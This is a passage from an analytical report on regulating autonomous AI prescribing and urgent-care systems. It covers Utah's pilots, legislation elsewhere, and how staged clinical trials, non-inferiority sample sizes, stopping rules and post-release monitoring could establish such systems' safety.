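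On paper, Nolla's contract protects patients slightly less than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets users who are physically harmed seek any remedy under laws it doesn't waive, "except as related to the relief granted". Doctronic's agreement has no such exception and isn't limited to physical harm. The difference may never matter, because the state's FAQ says that patients keep all their usual remedies in every pilot, but a defence lawyer could use it to contest a claim.

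### Bills elsewhere

Utah has also authorised renewal pilots for August AI and for Legion Health, whose pilot covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Arizona, Texas and Wyoming have regulatory sandboxes or are setting them up. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The institute's Adam Meier attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. That may explain some of it, but the American College of Physicians' request for independent safety data is reasonable whatever doctors' motives are.

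In Congress, Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Requiring both approvals would remove the weak point in Utah's position. According to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, such a law could displace state programmes like Utah's. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

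Utah hasn't decided what should replace the sandbox. Its slides for the medical board list four possibilities: AI working under a physician's supervision, evidence from structured trials, monitoring throughout the system's life, and something like a medical licence. Under the licence option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency". Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who favours licensing, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Under licensing, the state would have to decide which changes to an AI model require a new examination, because a developer can replace the model overnight.

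European law leaves less room for experiments like Utah's. In the European Union, each country decides which professionals may prescribe, and software that guides diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device. Most such software needs certification from an independent body before sale, and the EU's AI Act will add requirements on data quality and human oversight. In the UK, only doctors, dentists and other listed professionals may prescribe. The British medicines regulator helps developers test AI devices through a program called AI Airlock, but the program doesn't waive the prescribing rules. Allowing an AI to prescribe on its own would probably require new legislation in the UK and in most EU countries.

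## The clinical trials and monitoring that replacement would require

In Utah's pilots, a company can stop asking physicians to approve its AI's prescriptions once they have agreed with enough of the AI's decisions. The pilots don't require anyone to check whether patients treated by the AI do as well as similar patients who see a clinician. Researchers would have to make that comparison, with thousands of patients, before an AI system took over urgent care visits.

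### Four stages of testing

A developer could work up to the comparison gradually, starting with tests in which the AI affects nobody's care.

| Stage | What happens to the patient | What researchers can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A clinician treats them as usual and never sees the AI's decision | How often the AI would have been right, and when it would have escalated | How patients act on its advice |
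| Supervised use | The AI interviews them or drafts a plan, and a clinician approves it | Whether patients can use it, and what clinicians correct | Whether it is safe without the clinician |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides whether they get the AI or usual care | Whether the AI's patients do worse by more than a set margin | Rare harms, and results for other complaints |
| Monitored release | The AI treats anyone with one of a few named complaints | Rare harms, and changes over time | What happens to patients nobody follows up |

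Silent running is the cheapest stage, and it would have avoided the main flaw in the AMIE and Doctronic studies, in which clinicians could see the AI's output before making their own decisions. If researchers keep the output sealed until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis and treatment, the AI and the clinician can't influence each other. Researchers can also swab a random tenth of patients with sore throats, whatever the clinician decides, so that the reference standard doesn't depend on whom the clinician chose to test.

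Eye screening suits silent running well because a photograph contains everything an automated system needs. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran one on stored photographs from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics. Silent running in urgent care would mean interviewing each patient twice, because a recorded consultation contains only the answers to the clinician's questions and the AI would need to ask its own.

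Supervised use can't show a system is safe on its own, because the supervisors correct its mistakes. In the AMIE study, the physician who watched each chat spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Supervision can cover many patients, though. Included Health, a US virtual care company, gave an AI assistant to half of its patients for seven weeks and reviewed every clinical conversation daily. It reports that patients with the assistant had 65% fewer unnecessary handoffs to staff on standard-risk questions and were about as satisfied as the comparison group. Those results concern convenience, and reviewing conversations can't detect an illness that nobody mentioned.

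The randomised stage compares two services, one in which patients start with the AI and one in which they start with a clinician. Patients whom the AI escalates still count in the AI group, because leaving them out would compare the AI's easier cases with everyone in the clinician group.

The last stage covers only named complaints because a trial on sore throats provides no evidence about abdominal pain. Utah's pilots go from supervised use to monitored release without a randomised comparison in between. Stanford Law School notes that there was little evidence of Doctronic's performance before the launch.

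### What a run without errors can show

Developers often report that a pilot produced no serious errors. If a system makes a serious error in a share p of its cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the pilot would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a serious error, but any lower rate remains plausible.

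| Cases without a serious error | Rate still possible | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | AMIE's conversations on each of its two models |
| 100 | 3% | All of AMIE's conversations, or the first stage of Nolla's acne pilot |
| 250 | 1.2% | The reviews Doctronic needs for one group of drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | Doctronic's telehealth visits |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | |

The supervising physicians didn't have to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Brodeur and colleagues chose a sample of 100 to suit the clinic's patient volume and to match earlier studies with actors. That was a reasonable size for testing whether the method worked at all.

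Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) reports no invented symptoms or diagnoses in 500 visits. That result is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, or 60 patients a month in a service with 10,000 monthly visits.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error and that the software and the mix of patients stay the same. If reviewers notice only a third of errors, as the physicians reviewing AI-written messages did, the error rate could be 3.6% even though they found none in 250 cases.

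Small pilots are even less informative about hospital admissions and deaths, because these are rare after urgent care visits. In the Kenya trial, 31 of the 9,347 patients Agweyu and colleagues analysed (0.33%) were admitted to hospital or died within 14 days. At that rate, a pilot of 100 patients would have a 72% chance of having no such event. If an AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 52%.

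### How many patients the comparison needs

A non-inferiority trial can give a firmer answer, provided that it is large enough. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

- p is the share of patients expected to have a bad outcome in both groups.
- δ (delta) is the margin, the largest increase in that share that the trial will tolerate.
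- z_α is 1.96, which limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin.
- z_β is 1.28, which gives the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as usual care.

About 2% of the Kenyan patients had treatment failure, so p is 0.02. With a margin of one percentage point, the trial needs (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / 0.01² = 10.5 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 4,100 patients per arm. The last column of the table shows the total multiplied by 1.5, for reasons explained below.

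| Outcome | Usual rate | Margin | Patients per arm | Both arms | Both arms × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1 point | 4,100 | 8,200 | 12,400 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 0.5 points | 16,500 | 33,000 | 49,400 |
| Admission or death | 0.33% | 0.1 points | 69,000 | 138,000 | 207,000 |

Halving the margin δ quadruples the number of patients needed because the formula divides by δ². Rare outcomes require large trials because their margins have to be tiny. Even the 0.1-point margin in the last row allows one extra admission or death per 1,000 patients, an increase of almost a third.

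Trials need still more patients if they randomise clinicians or clinics instead of patients, because patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The multiplier, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per group and ρ (rho) measures how similar their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinical officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. If a trial randomised whole clinics with 600 patients each and the same ρ, the design effect would be about 4.4, and the smallest trial in the table would need 36,000 patients.

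A trial of AI working alone could avoid most of this by randomising individual patients. The Kenyan researchers randomised officers because officers might learn from the AI, which wouldn't happen if the AI worked alone.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending their trial. They were looking for a benefit and the last row is about ruling out a harm, but both require similar numbers of patients because the events are so rare.

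Carelessness in a non-inferiority trial tends to favour the AI, because anything that makes the groups more alike can hide harm. In an ordinary trial it tends to hide a benefit instead, so researchers have a strong incentive to prevent it. In a trial in Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI. The error affected 45 visits, which is minor in a trial of that size, but it shows how easily the comparison group can be exposed to the AI.

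Escalation also makes the groups more alike. If the AI hands 28% of its patients to clinicians, as Doctronic's did, and those patients do as well as if they had seen a clinician from the start, the AI could be 1.4 points worse for the patients it treats alone and the whole service would still meet a one-point margin. Investigators should therefore account for the expected escalation rate when they set the margin.

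### Who sets the margin

A one-point margin on a 2% failure rate means accepting up to 50% more failures. Choosing the margin requires a judgment about acceptable harm, which can't be made by statistics. For a new drug, researchers usually set the margin at some fraction of the standard drug's measured benefit over a placebo. Urgent care has no equivalent figure, because nobody has measured how much better patients with sore throats and rashes do when they see a clinician than when they stay at home.

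Developers want a wide margin because it makes the trial cheaper and easier to pass. Doctors' organisations have a financial interest in a narrow one. Patients who can get a same-day appointment should probably insist on a narrow margin, while patients 100 miles from a clinic might reasonably accept a wider one. The regulator should therefore consult patients and set the margin before the trial, and could limit approval to places where the alternative is no care.

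A trial needs to set its margin before the results are known. The Kenya trial's estimate of the effect on treatment failure ruled out more than about 1 extra failure per 1,000 patients, which would have met any margin in the table for that outcome. But the researchers had not set a margin in advance, and they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. For admissions and deaths, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could have nearly doubled.

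### What to count

Each of the obvious outcomes can mislead.

- **Return visits** are common and easy to count. But a patient who comes back because the pain got worse may be following good advice, and one who has lost faith in the service will go somewhere else.
- **Hospital admissions** matter more, but some are the right decision. Researchers should count the ones that follow a decision to send the patient home.
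- **Missed diagnoses** come to light only through later tests or visits. If clinicians order more tests than the AI, even a panel that doesn't know who treated the patient will find more of the clinicians' mistakes.
- **Antibiotic use** is known for every patient. If clinicians prescribed needless antibiotics at 10% of visits and the AI at 5%, a trial could detect the difference with about 580 patients per arm.

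Proving the AI's most likely benefits takes less time than ruling out its most serious dangers. A company could publish a sound trial on antibiotic prescribing years before anyone knew whether its system missed more cases of meningitis than clinicians do.

Agweyu and colleagues combined rare outcomes into one measure, treatment failure, in which a return visit counts as much as a death. This raises the event rate enough to make a trial affordable, but a system that reduced return visits could pass while causing more deaths. A trial of AI alone should set a separate limit on serious events, even if it can rule out only a large increase in them.

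Patients who don't come back are the hardest to account for, because some have recovered and others have got much worse. The Kenyan trial's research assistants kept ringing daily if a patient didn't answer, and lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700, partly because the trial had excluded anyone who couldn't or wouldn't take calls. Even so, 61 of the 90 were in the AI group. They made up 1.3% of that group, which is more than a half-point margin, so if the missing patients had done badly, the trial's result would have been different.

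Remote trials lose far more participants to follow-up. In the randomised Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, only 9% of participants reported a clinician's diagnosis afterwards. The study shows that researchers can randomise thousands of people online, but its follow-up would be far too incomplete for a safety trial. Researchers could use hospital and pharmacy records and insurance claims to trace many patients who never answer, including those who went to another clinic.

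A trial large enough to estimate the average result across all patients is usually too small to do so for any particular group. Only 136 of the Kenyan patients were over 55, so at a 2% failure rate, about three would have had treatment failure. Researchers can recruit extra older patients, people on many drugs and people who speak little English, and set a separate limit for each group. Or they can leave these groups out and release the AI only for the kinds of patients the trial covered, which is more honest than assuming that the result applies to the excluded groups.

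### The eye-screening precedent

In April 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system, IDx-DR, to work without a clinician checking its results. It looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can lead to blindness) in photographs taken at a primary care clinic. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the system is called "autonomous" because no physician reviews the images at the clinic. Its output is a recommendation to see an eye specialist, not a final diagnosis or a treatment.

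Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices between January and July 2017. Staff at the practices took the retinal photographs for the AI after four hours of training. Certified photographers then photographed a wider area of each patient's retinas and scanned them, and expert readers graded those images without seeing the AI's results.

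The trial had several features worth copying:

- The company locked the software before the first patient, and an outside firm kept the company from touching the software or seeing the results until the end.
- The researchers settled the design and thresholds with input from the FDA. The thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the formal test was whether the trial could rule out rates below 75% and 77.5%.
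- When too few patients had the disease, the researchers recruited people with higher blood sugar, and adjusted the specificity to allow for this.
- Forty patients had no usable reference reading. The researchers recalculated the results as if the AI had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 80.7%, still above the level they had to rule out.

An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87.2% in clinics to photographs taken by beginners, a better reference standard and a less selected group of patients. All three factors would apply to a chatbot that moves from written cases to a walk-in centre, where patients also have to supply the facts themselves.

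The trial didn't randomise anyone or measure whether patients kept their sight. That was acceptable for eye screening because every patient could have the reference test on the same day and the system had to detect only one disease. It missed 25 people with the disease, but they were due another screening, and it found 37 of the 38 people whose sight was most at risk. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether the system achieved its purpose of getting more people screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

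Urgent care has few of these advantages. No single test can show what is wrong with a patient, and a missed abscess can't wait for next year's appointment. Under IDx-DR's conditions, clinics are also not to rely on it for any other disease, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision. But a patient with a sore throat doesn't know which diseases to rule out. The closest equivalent in urgent care would be a narrow system with its own trial, such as one that treats simple urinary infections after a urine test.

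### When nurses and pharmacists replaced doctors

Health services have also used nurses in place of doctors. Shum and colleagues (2000), in *Nurse management of patients with minor illnesses in general practice*, randomly assigned 1,815 patients who had asked for same-day appointments at five English practices to a specially trained nurse or a doctor. Patients were slightly more satisfied with the nurses, who wrote prescriptions about as often as the doctors did. The nurses managed 73% of their patients without a doctor's input and escalated the rest, about the same share as Doctronic's AI escalates.

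Pharmacists have prescribed in trials too. *Randomized Trial of the Effect of Pharmacist Prescribing on Improving Blood Pressure in the Community* (Tsuyuki et al., 2015) compared pharmacist prescribing with usual care in 248 people in Alberta with poorly controlled blood pressure. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen 6.6 mm Hg further in the pharmacist group. A trial this small could give a clear answer because every patient had a blood pressure to measure. Most urgent care patients recover whatever care they receive, so a trial there would have to count the few who don't, which takes many more patients.

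The nurse trial was far too small to establish safety by the standard of the sample-size table. At a serious-event rate of 0.33%, each arm of about 900 patients would have had about three events. Supporters of AI can fairly ask why software should face a stricter test than nurses did.

The best argument for a larger trial of AI than of nurses is that a model will repeat its mistakes in every clinic that uses it. If one nurse misjudges abscesses, the harm is limited to that nurse's patients, and a colleague may notice. Nurses could also examine the patient and ask a doctor nearby, and they had years of supervised practice before the trial began. A software correction reaches every clinic at once, but somebody has to discover the mistake first. Still, the nurse trials are a good reason not to demand 138,000 patients before anything can start.

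### Whether trials are too slow

Developers replace their models every few months, so a trial result may describe a system that nobody uses any more. The Kenya trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI had released several stronger models by the time the results came out in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Waiting for trials also leaves people who can't get an appointment with neither a clinician nor the AI.

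The delay is shorter than it looks, however. The Kenya trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, and follow-up took two more. Analysis, writing and review took up most of the year between enrolment and publication. A regulator could act on the data within weeks if the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. A trial with a one-point margin would also need fewer patients than the Kenya trial did, if it randomised individuals.

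Without a trial, an AI could cause serious harm that no single clinic would notice. A clinic with 10,000 visits a year and the Kenyan rate of serious events would expect 33 admissions and deaths. If an AI raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points, the clinic would have 43, well within the usual variation from one year to the next. Across 5 million visits, the same increase would mean 5,000 more admissions and deaths.

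The argument about speed is therefore a convincing objection to requiring a trial large enough to detect rare harms before any release, because that trial would take longer than most models last, but it is a weak objection to an 8,200-patient trial of treatment failure. A sensible order would be to run the smaller trial before clinicians stop approving each case and to monitor for rarer harms after release, as long as that monitoring is actually done.

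The FDA is considering a similar trade. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The FDA outlines benchmark tests, then "clinical confirmation" modelled loosely on how physicians train and qualify, then monitoring in proportion to the risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and its examples extend to software that prescribes by itself. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the document is neither draft nor final guidance. The document contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

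One of the FDA's reasons applies strongly to urgent care. Older software accepted a limited set of inputs, so a manufacturer could test a representative sample. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical. Patients can describe a sore throat in more ways than any test set could include.

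### When the model changes

Existing device rules cover changes to software. IDx-DR's maker had to write a protocol defining which changes were large enough to require a new FDA submission. When the company later improved the algorithm and switched to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran another preregistered study at eight clinics from March to November 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a competing system, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

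The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a faster way to update devices. A manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan can still need one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

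Such plans suit a company that controls its own algorithm. A medical chatbot often runs on another company's LLM, which that company may change without asking. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how manufacturers can detect changes in the underlying model. For an autonomous system, the simplest answer is a contract under which the manufacturer uses only a fixed version that the supplier can't change, and that version stays available while the manufacturer tests the next one.

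The evidence needed should depend on the size of the change. The following scheme is one possibility.

| Change | Evidence before patients get it |
|---|---|
| Wording or a small software fix | Rerun stored cases and check for new serious errors |
| A new underlying model | Stored cases, silent running, then random assignment of patients to the old or new version |
| A new complaint or drug | All four stages |

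Comparing each version of the AI only with the one before would let quality decline. Five updates in a row could each be almost one percentage point worse than the last and still pass a trial that accepts results up to one point worse, and the failure rate could rise from 2% to nearly 7%. Some patients therefore have to keep seeing clinicians so that each version can be compared with a fixed standard.

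### Stopping rules and monitoring after release

Every trial needs rules for stopping early, written before researchers see any results. In the Kenya trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data on a schedule, including after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them. They set no formal rule for stopping based on evidence of effectiveness, reasoning that the AI only advised clinicians, but that reason would not apply to a trial of AI working alone.

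Suppose a trial must stop if 8 or more of the AI's first 1,000 patients are admitted to hospital or die. At the usual rate of 0.33%, about 3 would be expected, and the trial would stop by mistake 2% of the time. It would stop 34% of the time if the AI doubled the rate and 77% of the time if the AI tripled it. Because this rule would usually miss a doubling, the trial should also pause after even one death or permanent injury that an independent panel attributes to the AI's decision.

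The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring after release, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for drift, or gradual change in the system's inputs or outputs. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. All three kinds of monitoring are useful, but none tracks what happened to the patients. To catch a missed abscess, monitoring has to follow people after the conversation ends, for example by counting hospital admissions in the days after the AI advised them to stay at home.

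A rise in admissions is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because a bad flu season would also cause one. A service could keep randomising, sending a random tenth of its eligible patients to clinicians to provide a comparison group from the same season. It could then check the one-point margin for treatment failure after about 22,900 patients, of whom 2,300 would have seen clinicians. Checking the 0.1-point margin for admissions and deaths would take about 384,000 patients. No clinic could reach that number, but a national service might, if it followed up the patients properly. The results would cover several versions of the model, so they would be weaker evidence about any one version, but they would fairly test how the company manages its updates.

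Patients who prefer the AI might resent being randomly assigned to a clinician, and vice versa, so the service would have to ask for consent and would lose some patients. Random assignment would also cost money every year, and a company has little reason to pay for it unless a regulator requires it as a condition of release.

### Trials now under way

The study closest to the randomised stage is Google's with Included Health. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced in February that, once an ethics board had approved it, the study would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare Google's conversational AI with standard clinical practice. Google has since said it has launched the study. The announcement didn't give the number of patients, the main outcome or the margin, if there is one.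 It also didn't specify whether a clinician would approve the AI's decisions, which determines whether the trial could provide evidence about replacement.

Google's earlier evidence covers the stages before that. The Boston clinic study appeared in *The Lancet* in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists' ratings showed that AMIE's reasoning was non-inferior to that of 21 primary care doctors across 100 cases with several visits each. Actors played the patients, so the study provides no evidence about treatment failure or admissions.

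Other large studies have different aims. In November, Apple and OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI for clinicians, began studying what makes consumers trust health AI and how good its answers are, according to *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (Parduhn, 2026). Apple could use the findings to develop products.

Companies have little commercial reason to run the harder trials. IDx-DR's maker ran one because the FDA required clinical evidence before allowing sales of the system. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive says that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by avoiding features that would make them devices. A company that can release a system under a state agreement, or sell it as general health information, can skip a trial it might fail.
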